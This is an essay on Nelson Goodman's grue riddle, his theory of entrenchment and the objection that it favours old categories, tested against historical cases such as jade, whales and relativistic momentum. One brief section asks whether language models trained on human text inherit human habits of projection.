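# Does Inheriting Human Categories Make AI Systems Too Conservative? Goodman's Entrenchment and Its Critics

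## Grue, prediction and Goodman's idea of entrenchment

In the philosophy of science, entrenchment is the standing that a word or phrase gains from its record of use in prediction. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) introduced the term in his mid-1950s book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* to explain why it is legitimate to make predictions with the word "green" but not with "grue", a word he invented. Critics have objected that the theory favours old categories over new ones, and Goodman replied to them. The dispute now also matters in practice, because AI language models learn from human writing and may pick up human categories, including mistaken ones.

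A *predicate* is a word or phrase that applies to some things and not to others, such as "green" or "is radioactive". A general hypothesis joins two predicates, as in "all emeralds are green". To *project* a hypothesis is to adopt it after finding some of its cases true and before examining the rest. A hypothesis is *projectible* if its observed cases give reason to expect that it holds for the unobserved ones. Philosophers also use the word more loosely for the predicates in such a hypothesis.

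### The problem Goodman started from

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. The philosopher David Hume argued in 1739–40 that nobody can justify induction, if justifying it means showing that it will not lead people astray. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), Goodman accepted this argument and concluded that the demand for such a justification was misplaced, since deductive logic cannot meet it either.

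In practice, logicians compare their rules with the particular inferences that people accept. They reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to give up, and they amend a rule if it forbids an inference they are unwilling to reject. They keep adjusting both until rules and judgments agree. The philosopher John Rawls later named this procedure "reflective equilibrium". Goodman thought that induction could be justified in the same way and in no other. He thought Hume was basically right that people predict out of habit, but that this account was incomplete because someone still had to write down the rules that correspond to the habit.

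One piece of copper that conducts electricity is some evidence that all copper does, but one man in a room who is a third son is no evidence that the other men there are third sons. The two inferences have the same form: this A is a B, so all As are Bs. Philosophers call the statement that all copper conducts electricity *lawlike*, because its cases confirm it and it supports claims about circumstances that have not arisen, such as that this spoon would conduct if it were copper. The statement that all the men in the room are third sons could be true, but only by accident, and nobody would infer from it that a stranger would have been a third son if he had walked in.

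Most people can sort examples like these without a theory. In a July 1947 letter to the philosophers W.V. Quine and Morton White, Goodman said that he could not adequately define projectibility but could usually tell whether a given predicate was projectible. He wanted a general rule that would match those judgments.

### The emeralds

The grue example shows why the form of a hypothesis cannot supply that rule. Pick some future time *t*, for instance the first moment of the year 2050. Goodman's definition then runs as follows:

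- A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue.

Now suppose a gemologist has examined a thousand emeralds, all before *t*, and found each one green. Each is also grue, by the first half of the definition. So all thousand are favourable cases of both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", and none is an unfavourable case of either. If favourable cases were all that mattered, the two hypotheses would have equal support.

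The first hypothesis implies that an emerald first examined after *t* will be green. The second implies that it will be grue, which in this case means blue. The same thousand observations therefore support two predictions that cannot both be true.

The grue hypothesis does not require emeralds to change colour at *t*, though readers sometimes think it does. A green emerald recorded in the notebook stays green after *t*, and it also stays grue, because the gemologist examined it before *t*. The green and grue hypotheses differ only in their predictions about the emeralds still in the ground.

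Any other colour could replace blue in the definition. A predicate could cover green things examined before *t* and yellow things otherwise, or red things otherwise, and so on. Each of these predicates fits every observation in the notebook. If induction worked with any predicate, a thousand green emeralds would support predicting any colour for the next emerald, and so would give no reason to expect one colour over another. Induction must therefore be limited to certain predicates, and Goodman called the problem of how to choose them the "new riddle of induction".

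### Why the mention of a time does not settle it

The obvious reply is that "grue" is defective because its definition mentions a particular time, much as "man in this room" mentions a particular place. In 1947 Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, proposed allowing only purely qualitative predicates in induction. This would exclude predicates whose definitions refer to individual times or places, which philosophers call *positional*.

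Goodman's answer needs one more invented word. A thing is *bleen* if someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is green. The four predicates then divide things up like this:

| | Examined before *t* | Not examined before *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Green things | grue | bleen |
| Blue things | bleen | grue |

People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words, and who met "green" only later as a technical term, would have to define it. The top row gives their definition: a thing is green if someone examines it before *t* and it is grue, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is bleen. This definition is correct, and it mentions a time. The bottom row gives a similar definition of "blue". To these speakers, "green" and "blue" would look positional and "grue" and "bleen" simple.

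Each of the two languages can define everything in the other, so whether a predicate mentions a time depends on which language one starts from. Carnap's test gives English speakers the answer they want only because they start from English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that no criterion of syntax or meaning can separate the predicates fit for induction from the rest. But the symmetry is between definitions, and green things may still have something in common in the world that grue things lack. Several of Goodman's rivals argued that they do, while Goodman himself looked for the difference in what people have predicted in the past.

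### Entrenchment and the overriding rule

Goodman set out his own theory in the fourth and last chapter of the book, starting with what he called *actual projection*. A hypothesis is actually projected when people adopt it after finding some of its cases true and while others are still unexamined. It is not enough that somebody could have formed the hypothesis or that the evidence fitted it. This is why "grue" does not share the history of "green". Everyone who predicted that the next emerald would be green had evidence that fitted "grue" equally well, but they adopted the hypothesis about green.

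He then sorted hypotheses by their relation to the evidence at a given time. A hypothesis is *supported* if some of its cases have turned out true, *violated* if any have turned out false, and *exhausted* if no unexamined cases remain. For example, "all the emeralds in this drawer are green" is exhausted once someone has looked at every stone in the drawer. An exhausted hypothesis may well be true, but it leaves nothing to predict. Goodman compared the predicates only of hypotheses that are supported, unviolated and unexhausted.

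Entrenchment matters only when the evidence leaves more than one hypothesis open, and it cannot save a hypothesis that has a counterexample. "All swans are white" uses two familiar predicates, but one black swan refutes it.

A predicate becomes entrenched when people actually project hypotheses that contain it. People have projected "green" many times, about leaves, gemstones, unripe fruit and much else, but have almost never projected "grue". Goodman also counted projections of any other predicate that applies to exactly the same things. The French "vert" and the English "green" therefore share one record, to the extent that they apply to the same objects, and a new synonym would start with that whole record. In effect, the grouping becomes entrenched, whatever word people use for it. This doesn't help "grue", because green things and grue things are different collections, even though every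 emerald examined so far belongs to both.

A predicate can also have *inherited* entrenchment, which comes from an older, more general predicate. When gallium was discovered in 1875, nobody had ever projected a hypothesis about samples of gallium. But "chemical element" was already well entrenched, since chemists had repeatedly examined a few samples of an element and predicted the melting point or density of the rest. Because gallium is a chemical element, "sample of gallium" immediately inherited entrenchment from that predicate. Goodman compared the inherited entrenchment of two predicates only when neither had earned much more entrenchment than the other, so a new predicate cannot override a much better established one because of what it inherited.

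Goodman could then say when one hypothesis *overrides* another. Both must be supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and they must conflict, meaning that they assign to some thing predicates that cannot both apply to it. The hypothesis with the better entrenched predicates overrides the other, unless it conflicts with a hypothesis that is even better entrenched. This exception prevents a hypothesis that is itself overridden from overriding another.

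Three definitions complete the theory:

- A hypothesis is *projectible* if it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden.
- It is *unprojectible* if it is unsupported, violated, exhausted or overridden.
- It is *nonprojectible* if it and some hypothesis that conflicts with it are both supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and neither of the two is overridden.

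In the emerald case, the same thousand stones support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" shortly before *t*. Neither hypothesis is violated, since the gemologist has found no counterexample to either, and neither is exhausted, since there are more emeralds to find. They conflict over any emerald that nobody examines before *t*, which is green on the first hypothesis and blue on the second. Both begin with the predicate "emerald", so only "green" and "grue" need comparing, and "green" is far better entrenched. No better entrenched hypothesis conflicts with the green one, so it overrides the grue hypothesis, which becomes unprojectible. The variants with yellow, red and other colors are overridden in the same way, which leaves "all emeralds are green" projectible.

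Two conflicting hypotheses are both "nonprojectible" if neither overrides the other and no third, better entrenched hypothesis overrides them. Suppose a botanist on a newly explored island coins two terms for a type of leaf. The terms agree on every leaf collected so far but disagree about the leaves on the far side of the island, and neither has any entrenchment, earned or inherited. Matching hypotheses framed with the two terms then conflict, and there is no record to decide between them. Goodman's rule doesn't allow the botanist to project either hypothesis, so the botanist needs to examine more leaves.

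### Valid predictions and true ones

Goodman was sorting valid inductive inferences from invalid ones, and a valid induction can have a false conclusion, so his account is not meant to show that emeralds found after *t* will be green. If the first emerald a miner digs up after *t* is blue, the prediction of green was wrong, but on Goodman's account it was still the prediction to make, given what people had observed and projected up to that time. Somebody who had bet on blue because of the grue hypothesis would have been right by luck. The blue stone would affect which predictions to make from then on, since it violates "all emeralds are green" but is consistent with "all emeralds are grue."

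Entrenchment depends on how often people have projected a predicate, and some of those projections later failed, so it does not measure success. The theory should therefore not be read as an argument that "green" will go on working because it has worked well so far. That argument would itself be an induction, and Hume's objection would apply to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Goodman describes how people in fact choose their predicates and does not offer an ultimate justification of the choice.

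The imaginary speakers who grew up with "grue" would presumably have projected it for centuries, so by Goodman's rule they should expect blue emeralds after *t*. Goodman has no neutral standpoint from which to say that they are mistaken. On his account, projectibility depends on the language that people use and have used to describe the world. He was content with this, and it fits the view he later called irrealism, roughly that there are many versions of the world and no single world behind them against which to check them all. Many of his readers were less content, since a rule based on people's existing habits gives no obvious way to tell whether an old habit is a good one.

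### From human habits to language models

Language models are first trained on human writing, in a stage called *pretraining*. As Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes it, the system is given the opening of a document, such as a news article or a piece of code, and learns to predict what comes next. A second stage, post-training, adjusts how the resulting assistant responds, for example by promoting knowledgeable and helpful answers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that post-training mostly refines human-like characters the model has already learned, although it is less confident that this will remain true as post-training becomes longer and more intensive. Human text is full of predictions about green things and contains almost none about grue things, so a model that learns to continue it could well learn to project as people do. There is some direct evidence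 of a similar habit. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) reports that models trained purely on next-word prediction come to extend a new property from one thing to others in its category (from robins to sparrows, say, more readily than from robins to trout), and that the tendency strengthens even with further pretraining on text unrelated to the taxonomy. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, likewise expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default. Neither source shows that a model weighs predicates by their record of past projection, as Goodman's rule would require. But if models do take over human habits of projection, mistakes included, they might be worse at science, where progress sometimes depends on giving up a familiar category. They might also be safer, because people could better anticipate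 how they will generalise.

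## The objection that entrenchment favours old categories

A rule that ranks predicates by their past use will usually rank old ones above new ones. The *conservatism objection* is the charge that this makes entrenchment a poor guide to prediction, since scientists often make progress by replacing an old category with a better one. It combines three complaints:

- A good new predicate has no record, so it should lose to an old rival.
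- A bad old predicate keeps its record, so the theory cannot explain why people give it up.
- A long record may be an accident of history, so it cannot show that a category is right.

If Goodman's rule rejects good new predicates or keeps bad old ones, it fails by his own standard of agreement with the inferences people accept. Answering the complaint about accident would also require a reason to trust the record at all, which Goodman thought nobody could supply.

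### The published attacks

Howard Kahane was among the first to attack the theory in print. In *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965), he observed that Goodman had refuted other people's solutions to the new riddle, but very little had been published about Goodman's own. Kahane thought that solution was inadequate too. He offered some counterexamples to illustrate a general objection to the whole theory, and others against particular parts he considered vital to it. Robert Ackermann responded in the same journal, and Kahane answered him in *Discussion* (1967).

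Andrzej Zabludowski began a longer dispute in 1974 with his paper *Concerning a Fiction about How Facts Are Forecast*. He argued that Goodman's definitions leave hardly any hypothesis projectible, because nearly every hypothesis conflicts with another that is about as well entrenched.

The platypus, though not Zabludowski's own example, shows how such a conflict can arise. European naturalists first saw a platypus skin in the late 1790s, but they did not know for certain that the animal laid eggs until 1884. In the meantime they had plenty of evidence for both "all furred animals bear live young" and "all animals with bills lay eggs". The platypus has fur and a bill, so the two hypotheses conflict. All the predicates are old and familiar, so neither hypothesis overrides the other, and on Goodman's definitions both are nonprojectible. Read strictly, those definitions mean that, because of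 the platypus, a naturalist in 1850 could not use the first hypothesis to predict that an unfamiliar species of rabbit would bear live young.

If Zabludowski was right, entrenchment settles too few questions, whereas the conservatism objection is that it settles some of them wrongly. Other philosophers joined the debate, and *An improvement on Zabludowski's critique of Goodman's theory of projection* (1975) appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* a year after his first paper. Zabludowski continued until 1982, and Goodman replied with Joseph Ullian. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, calls the attacks ingenious and the rebuttals equally brilliant. Creath, in *A Query on Entrenchment*, also credits Goodman and his associates with an ingenious defence, although he thought one obstacle to applying the theory remained.

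Much of this literature concerns the exact wording of the definitions, which Goodman revised. The conservatism objection is harder to answer by rewording, because it challenges the idea of counting past projections.

### Good new predicates and their old rivals

Some new predicates have no old rival. "Sample of gallium" displaced nothing when chemists began to use it, so the overriding rule never applied. The difficulty arises when a new predicate matches an old one on every case examined so far but differs from it on the rest. This is true of "grue" and "green", but it was also true of some of the best new ideas in science and the ideas they replaced.

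According to classical physics, the momentum of a moving body equals its mass times its velocity. According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, it is that product divided by √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *v* is the body's speed and *c* is the speed of light. For a shell travelling at 1,000 metres per second, the two formulas differ by about six parts in a trillion, which nobody in 1850 could have measured. At half the speed of light, they differ by about 15%.

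If someone had written down the relativistic formula for momentum in 1850, every measurement then on record would have supported both "all bodies have the classical momentum" and "all bodies have the relativistic momentum". Neither hypothesis would have had a counterexample, and both would have had unexamined cases. They conflict over very fast bodies. Physicists had projected the classical predicate for more than a century and had never projected the relativistic one, so by Goodman's rule the classical hypothesis overrides the relativistic one and makes it unprojectible. The rule makes "All emeralds are grue" unprojectible for the same reason.

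A defender could accept this, because in 1850 nobody had any reason to expect the relativistic formula to hold, and a physicist who adopted it would have been guessing. The rule also stops favouring the classical formula as soon as there is evidence against it, which came when Walter Kaufmann measured fast electrons in the early 1900s. On this view, an old predicate can delay a good new one only until somebody finds a case where they differ.

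But the rule gives little help after that point either. Physicists now had two new formulas for fast electrons, one from Max Abraham and one from Hendrik Lorentz and Einstein. Neither had a record worth comparing. Kaufmann thought his measurements favoured Abraham's, but they later proved too imprecise to decide between them. Einstein kept to his own formula, partly because it belonged to a theory that covered a much wider range of phenomena. That may well be a good reason to prefer one new predicate to another, but it doesn't depend on how often anyone had projected either.

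The strongest version of this objection is that entrenchment does not distinguish among new predicates. Scientists treat some unfamiliar predicates as serious candidates and others as philosophers' inventions, even before they have the decisive observations. But a count of past projections gives a promising new predicate and a perverse one the same score, close to zero.

### Jade and the predicates that keep their record

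A *bad kind* is a grouping that people have long used for prediction but whose members turn out not to share the properties the predictions assumed. Philosophers' usual example is jade.

People in China have carved jade for thousands of years. Until the eighteenth century, almost all of it was what mineralogists now call nephrite. Then large quantities of a second stone, jadeite, began to arrive from Burma, and carvers and buyers came to treat it as jade too. The word "jade" comes from the Spanish *piedra de ijada*, "stone of the loins", a name the Spanish gave to green stones they found in Central America. They believed the stones relieved pain in the side and kidneys, and "nephrite" comes from a Latin name based on the same belief.

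The French chemist Alexis Damour separated the two stones. He analysed nephrite in 1846, and in 1863 he showed that the green stone from Burma had a different composition and named it jadeite. The two differ in other ways that a collector can measure:

| | Nephrite | Jadeite |
|---|---|---|
| Main metals | calcium, magnesium, iron | sodium, aluminium |
| Typical density (g/cm³) | 2.95 | 3.33 |
| Hardness (Mohs scale, 1 to 10) | 6 to 6.5 | 6.5 to 7 |
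| Typical refractive index | 1.61 | 1.66 |

Suppose a collector who has never heard of Damour measures twenty pieces of jade, all of which happen to be nephrite. Their densities average 2.95 and typically vary by about 0.03. The collector concludes that all jade has a density between 2.85 and 3.05. This hypothesis has twenty favourable cases, no unfavourable ones and many cases left to examine. "Jade" is as well entrenched as any predicate for a stone, and no conflicting hypothesis about jade has a better record, so the collector's hypothesis is projectible by Goodman's rule.

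The collector then buys a 50-cubic-centimetre carving and predicts that it will weigh about 147.5 grams. It is jadeite, so it weighs about 166.5 grams, 19 grams (13%) more than predicted.

Measuring more nephrite would have made the collector more confident about jade in general without improving the prediction for the jadeite carving. Increasing the sample from twenty pieces to two thousand shrinks the margin of error on nephrite's average density from about 0.014 to about 0.0013, but the prediction is still wrong by 0.38.

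A false prediction does not refute Goodman, because he never claimed that valid inductions would come true. The jadeite carving also rightly eliminates the hypothesis about density by providing a counterexample. The problem is that failed projections count towards a word's entrenchment as much as successful ones, so "jade" has the same standing in the next inquiry as it had before.

Say the collector next measures how strongly jade bends light, again using only nephrite, and finds a refractive index of about 1.61 every time. The hypothesis "All jade has a refractive index of about 1.61" is supported, has no known counterexample and uses the same well-entrenched predicate, so it is projectible, even though it is false of jadeite. The collector could make the same mistake about hardness, melting behaviour and chemical composition, and would need a new counterexample to correct each one. A mineralogist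 would have begun to doubt that jade was a single kind after one or two failures.

The overriding rule also gives the collector no reason to retreat to a narrower claim. "All nephrite has a refractive index of about 1.61" is safer than the hypothesis about jade, but the two do not conflict, since they make the same prediction for every piece of nephrite. One hypothesis can override another only when they conflict, so the rule cannot choose between these two, which differ in breadth.

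Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher of mind, made a similar point in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992). He imagined people who had many cases supporting "jade is green" and then discovered that all their samples were jadeite. They would no longer think they had good evidence about jade, because they would have none about nephrite. Kim concluded that "jade" is not projectible, since it amounts to "jadeite or nephrite". His main aim was to show that a mental state such as pain would be just as unfit for scientific laws if it depended on quite different physical structures in different creatures.

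Kim's argument has a limit. Someone who samples both minerals and finds that both are tough and take a high polish has good evidence that the same is true of jade in general. Kim would reply that this is two inductions, one about each mineral, reported in a single sentence. That seems right, but jewellers and archaeologists still talk about jade because the two stones share most of the properties that matter to a carver. Mineralogists stopped using "jade" as the name of a single mineral while everyone else kept the word, so the discovery made it less useful for some predictions but not for others.

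Philosophers of language disagree about whether Damour discovered something about what "jade" had always meant. Hilary Putnam used the example in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) to support his view that a substance's hidden structure helps determine what its name applies to. Jade turned out to have two structures, so the word applied to both. Joseph LaPorte looked more closely at the history in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004) and disagreed. Chinese carvers and dealers noticed that the Burmese stone was unlike the jade they knew, and they could have declined to call it jade. On LaPorte's account, their earlier use of the word left open whether it applied to the new stone, and they chose to extend it.

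### Vermes, Radiata and fish

Some classifications of animals also failed, with different outcomes. Carl Linnaeus, the Swedish naturalist who founded modern biological naming, divided animals into six classes in the 1758 edition of his *Systema Naturae*. One class, *Vermes* (worms), included earthworms, snails, octopuses, jellyfish, starfish and many other animals that did not fit elsewhere. Linnaeus described both insects and Vermes as having a single-chambered heart and cold, pale blood, and he distinguished insects by their antennae and Vermes by their tentacles.

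A naturalist who relied on this would have expected those features in the next creature assigned to the class. But earthworms have red blood, an octopus has three hearts, and a jellyfish has no heart at all. Georges Cuvier, a French anatomist, began to break up the group in the 1790s after dissecting its members, and his colleague Jean-Baptiste Lamarck divided it further. Zoologists eventually dropped Vermes as a class. People still use the word "worm" in everyday speech, and zoologists use it loosely to describe a body shape.

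Cuvier's replacement also had problems. In 1812 he sorted all animals into four branches by body plan, especially the plan of their nervous systems. He put starfish, sea urchins, jellyfish and corals in the branch *Radiata*, along with parasitic worms and microscopic creatures. Members of this branch were supposed to have their parts arranged around a centre, like the spokes of a wheel, and little or no nervous system.

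Parasitic worms do not fit that description, since they have a left and a right side and nerves running along the body. Adult starfish look like a much better fit, but in the 1840s Johannes Müller found that the larvae of starfish and their relatives also have a left and a right side. The wheel-like arrangement appears only as the animal matures. In 1848 Rudolf Leuckart separated the starfish group from the jellyfish and corals, and later work on embryos and genes placed starfish closer to vertebrates than to jellyfish. Zoologists gave up Cuvier's branch, though some later used the name "Radiata" for a narrower group of jellyfish, corals and similar animals.

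Radiata is a problem for any theory that judges a category by how long it has been in use, because in 1812 it had hardly been used. Zoologists adopted it because of Cuvier's anatomical work and reputation. It may have inherited some entrenchment from a more general predicate such as "branch of the animal kingdom", but the categories in every competing scheme could have inherited it too. New categories can therefore also fail, and a critic of Goodman should not assume that whatever is new in science is better.

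English speakers once used "fish" for almost anything that lived in water, as "shellfish", "starfish" and "jellyfish" still show. This included whales, which Linnaeus classed as fish in the early editions of *Systema Naturae*. Someone who had examined cod, herring and salmon could then predict that a whale would have gills, be cold-blooded and lay eggs. But whales breathe air, are warm-blooded, and bear and suckle live young. Linnaeus moved them to the mammals in 1758.

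Sixty years later the question came before a New York court, in a case Phillips recounts in *Cetacean semantics*. A state law required the inspection of "fish oils", and an inspector named Maurice accused a merchant named Judd of buying three uninspected kegs of sperm whale oil. Judd admitted the facts but denied that the law covered whale oil. Samuel Latham Mitchill, an eminent naturalist, testified "that a whale is no more a fish than a man", but the jury found for the inspector.

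The jurors had to decide what a word in a commercial law covered, and the oil trade's way of grouping its goods did not depend on how whales breathe, so their verdict need not mean they were behind the science. According to Phillips, the philosopher Mark Sainsbury finds in the case a paradox that requires careful principles about how words get their meanings. On the simplest reading, Mitchill and the jury used one word for two groupings, each of which supports some predictions and not others.

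Zoologists narrowed "fish" by removing the whales, and most other people eventually did the same. The narrower group still does not form one complete branch of the tree of life, since lungfish are more closely related to humans than to salmon. Biologists still find the category convenient, because animals with gills and fins that live in water have much in common whatever their ancestry.

Zoologists dropped Vermes and Cuvier's Radiata and narrowed "fish", while mineralogists split jade into two minerals and left the word to jewellers. They made these changes after finding that each category's members did not share what they were supposed to share. These discoveries barely altered the number of past projections, so that number cannot explain why the specialists changed their minds.

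### Whether a long record is an accident

A critic could ask why a long record of use should count in a predicate's favour, even if nobody had ever had to give up a category. Dorst reports that philosophers often regard a mere history of use as too much a matter of chance to be the foundation of an inductive logic, but that they rarely argue the point with much rigour. Many seem to find it obvious that Goodman described what people do when he should have justified it.

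The history of jade illustrates the objection. Chinese carvers built up a record of using a category that consisted almost entirely of nephrite because that was the stone they could get. If mines in Burma had supplied them from the beginning, the category would have included jadeite too, and its record would have been just as long. The difference would have come from trade routes, which have no bearing on which stones are chemically alike.

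People also project some categories more often than others because they care about them more. Merchants had strong reasons to make predictions about whale oil, while few people had any reason to make them about starfish larvae. Frequent projection of a category may therefore show only that its members were valuable, dangerous or taxed, not that they are alike.

Dorst separates two tasks that critics tend to merge: distinguishing acceptable inductions from unacceptable ones, and explaining why the acceptable ones deserve acceptance. An accidental feature can be enough for the first task. If every reliable book in a library happened to have a red cover, a reader could use the colour to find reliable books without supposing that a red cover makes a book reliable. Goodman took on only the first task, so the complaint that entrenchment is accidental has force only for someone who thinks he also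 owed an answer to the second.

The complaint is serious, though, for a reader deciding whether to keep or replace a category. That reader wants to know whether the category's past use is a reason to keep it, and cannot learn this from a rule that merely summarises current practice.

Dorst then raises a difficulty, taken from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, that would trouble Goodman even on his own terms. In Kripke's example, someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person had always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum the person had done before fits both functions. The sceptic asks what fact about the past shows that the person meant plus, and it is surprisingly hard to find one.

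The same question arises for "green". Because the class becomes entrenched rather than the word, the record of "green" counts in favour of the class of green things only if past speakers used the word for that class. But everything they applied it to before *t* was also grue. If those uses alone do not determine which class they had in mind, nobody can tell from the record which class is entrenched. Dorst concludes that facts about entrenchment are no easier to discover than facts about which classes matter in nature, although the theory was attractive largely because it seemed to need only the more accessible facts.

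Jade raises this worry without any invented words. Before jadeite arrived from Burma, carvers had made centuries of predictions about pieces that were nearly all nephrite. If their word already covered any stone that looked and worked like jade, then the entrenched category included jadeite, and they could legitimately extend their expectations to the new stone. If the word covered only nephrite, then jadeite had no record of past predictions to justify doing so. If LaPorte is right that earlier use left the word's scope open, then even a complete list of the carvers' predictions would not settle which category was entrenched.

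## Goodman's defence, tested on new and failed categories

Goodman expected the conservatism objection. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* he warned that rejecting every unfamiliar predicate would stunt the language, because scientists keep introducing useful ones. He argued that his theory allows new predicates such as "conducts electricity" and "is radioactive". He was right about these, but the theory has much more trouble with a new category that cuts across an old one, as "mammal" cut across "fish" in the eighteenth century.

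### How a new predicate gets in

Goodman distinguished entrenchment from familiarity. Everyone understands the predicate "born on a Tuesday", but hardly anyone has examined a few people born on a Tuesday and drawn a conclusion about the rest, so it is familiar but poorly entrenched. An unfamiliar predicate can also be well entrenched. In 1787 Antoine Lavoisier and other French chemists proposed the name "sulphuric acid" for what people had called oil of vitriol. Nobody had made predictions with the new name, but it applied to the same substance as the old one. Predicates that apply to the same things share a record of past predictions, so "sulphuric acid" was well entrenched from the start.

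That covers new words for old groupings. For new groupings, Goodman relied mainly on how little his rule forbids. It removes a hypothesis only when the hypothesis conflicts with a better entrenched one, so people can freely start using a new predicate if it contradicts nothing they already project.

Radioactivity is a case of this kind. In 1896 the physicist Henri Becquerel found that uranium salts darken a photographic plate even through black paper. Marie Curie then measured the effect in many substances, and in 1898 she and her husband Pierre introduced the word "radioactive". Suppose she had tested twenty uranium compounds, found them all active, and wondered whether she could project "all uranium compounds are radioactive". The hypothesis would have twenty favourable cases, no unfavourable ones, and many compounds still to test.

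A hypothesis conflicts with Curie's only if it implies that some uranium compound gives off no such rays. "All minerals are inactive" implies this, and its predicates may well be older, but every active uranium mineral is a counterexample to it. A hypothesis with a counterexample cannot override another, so Curie's hypothesis is projectible even though "radioactive" has no record. "Conducts electricity" would have qualified in the same way after 1729, when Stephen Gray found that some materials carry an electric charge over long distances and others do not.

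A philosopher could still invent a rival, such as "radioactive if someone tests it before 2050, and otherwise inactive", which also fits Curie's twenty compounds. Goodman could appeal to inherited entrenchment, which can decide between the two predicates because neither has a record of its own. Physicists in 1898 had already made many predictions about kinds of radiation, including light, radiant heat and X-rays. "Radioactive" picks out things that give off another kind of radiation, so it can inherit entrenchment from the older predicate "kind of radiation", while the invented rival has no parent with a comparable record.

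### Evidence from related cases

Goodman also recognised that scientists rarely judge a hypothesis by its own cases alone. He used the example of bags of marbles to explain how other evidence affects their judgment.

Suppose someone draws one red marble from a bag and wonders whether all the marbles in that bag are red. They have already emptied a dozen other bags from the same pile, and each held only white marbles or only blue ones. Those marbles came from other bags, so they are not instances of "all the marbles in this bag are red". But they support what Goodman called an *overhypothesis*, the more general hypothesis that every bag in the pile holds marbles of one colour, and this makes the hypothesis about the red marbles more credible. If the dozen bags had each held mixed colours, they would have made it less credible.

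A calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose every bag is all red, all white, or half red and half white, and that all-red and all-white bags are equally common. If 90% of the bags hold a single colour, drawing one red marble makes it 90% likely that the whole bag is red. If only 10% do, the same draw makes it only 10% likely.

Goodman himself ranked hypotheses as more or less projectible, without using probabilities, and he let an overhypothesis affect the ranking only if it was projectible itself. Carvalho (2018) points out in *Goodman e o projeto de uma definição construtiva de “indução válida”* that Goodman saw little to gain from trying to show that some predictions are more probable than others.

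Overhypotheses can make new predicates more projectible. Suppose that when the word "radioactive" was only months old, Curie had tested just two thorium compounds and found both active. She would have had little direct evidence about thorium, but if the compounds she had tested of each other element were either all active or all inactive, she could reasonably have expected the remaining thorium compounds to be active too.

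### The charge of luck

Critics also found it suspicious that the right predicates happened to be the well entrenched ones. Goodman answered that this was no coincidence, because the well entrenched predicates "have thereby become the right ones". Goodman (1984) repeated the point three decades later: "Rightness of categorization, in my view, derives from rather than underlies entrenchment."

Goodman accepted that there might be a reason people came to project certain predicates. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1966 that projectible predicates are those whose application people can settle by observation. As Carvalho recounts, Goodman was not persuaded, but he added that even a successful argument of this kind would not affect his definition. It would only show that psychology rather than chance had determined the early choices.

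This answer is consistent, because the charge of luck assumes that categories can be right or wrong independently of what people project, and Goodman denied that. But his answer makes it hard to describe a mistake. If projecting a category makes it right, then the category of fish that included whales was right for centuries and later became wrong. A zoologist would say that it had always been a poor guide to the anatomy of whales, and that people eventually found this out.

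### A whale nobody has examined

Howard Kahane's *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* gave counterexamples to the first published version of Goodman's rules. In a 1973 note to his own book, Goodman wrote that such counterexamples had led to a simpler and more durable rule. This section tests that simpler rule, by which the better entrenched of two conflicting hypotheses overrides the other.

The test needs a feature that differs between fish and mammals and that nobody has yet checked in a whale, such as whether mature red blood cells have a nucleus. In fish they almost always do, and in mammals they don't. Imagine a naturalist shortly after 1758, when Linnaeus introduced the class of mammals and put whales in it. The naturalist has a better microscope than anyone had at the time and has examined blood from 200 fish and 200 mammals, but none from a whale or a dolphin. Most people still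 use "fish" in the old sense, which includes whales.

| | "All fish have nuclei in their red blood cells" | "All mammals have red blood cells without nuclei" |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable cases | 200 | 200 |
| Counterexamples | none | none |
| Unexamined cases | many, including whales | many, including whales |
| Record of the main predicate | centuries of predictions about "fish" | almost none for "mammal" |
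| Prediction for a whale | nuclei | no nuclei |

Both hypotheses are supported, have no known counterexamples, and still have untested cases. They conflict over whales, which belong to both groups. The predicates about nuclei are equally new, so only "fish" and "mammal" need comparing, and "fish" is far better entrenched. The hypothesis about fish therefore overrides the one about mammals, and the naturalist should predict that a whale's red blood cells have nuclei, when in fact they have none.

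Older predicates that apply to whales are poor substitutes for "mammal". "Warm-blooded animal" and "animal that breathes air" had both been in use for a long time, but they also apply to birds, whose red blood cells have nuclei. Birds therefore refute the hypothesis that all members of either group have red blood cells without nuclei. "Animal that suckles its young" applies to the same things as "mammal", so the two would share a record of past predictions. This adds little to the record of "mammal", because people had mostly made predictions about cattle, dogs or four-footed beasts and had seldom generalised about everything that gives milk.

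The rule also prevents the naturalist from making some predictions that have nothing to do with whales. Once the hypothesis about mammals is unprojectible, the naturalist cannot use any part of it, even to predict what a giraffe's blood is like. A narrower hypothesis about land mammals would avoid the conflict and give the right answer for giraffes and every other mammal not in dispute.

Goodman never promised true predictions, but his rule fails here by his own standard, because it forbids an inference that a careful naturalist would accept. People already knew that whales breathe air, have warm blood and suckle their young. Someone who knew this would reasonably expect whale blood to resemble a cow's more than a cod's. The naturalist therefore had a reason to prefer the new hypothesis, whereas a physicist in 1850 had no such reason to prefer the relativistic formula for momentum.

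Goodman did require inductions to take account of all the available evidence. In *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978), he explains that an argument from the favourable cases of a hypothesis is not right if it leaves out the unfavourable ones. But a suckling whale is neither a favourable nor an unfavourable case of a hypothesis about blood cells, so the naturalist can report everything known about whales and the rule will still give the same answer.

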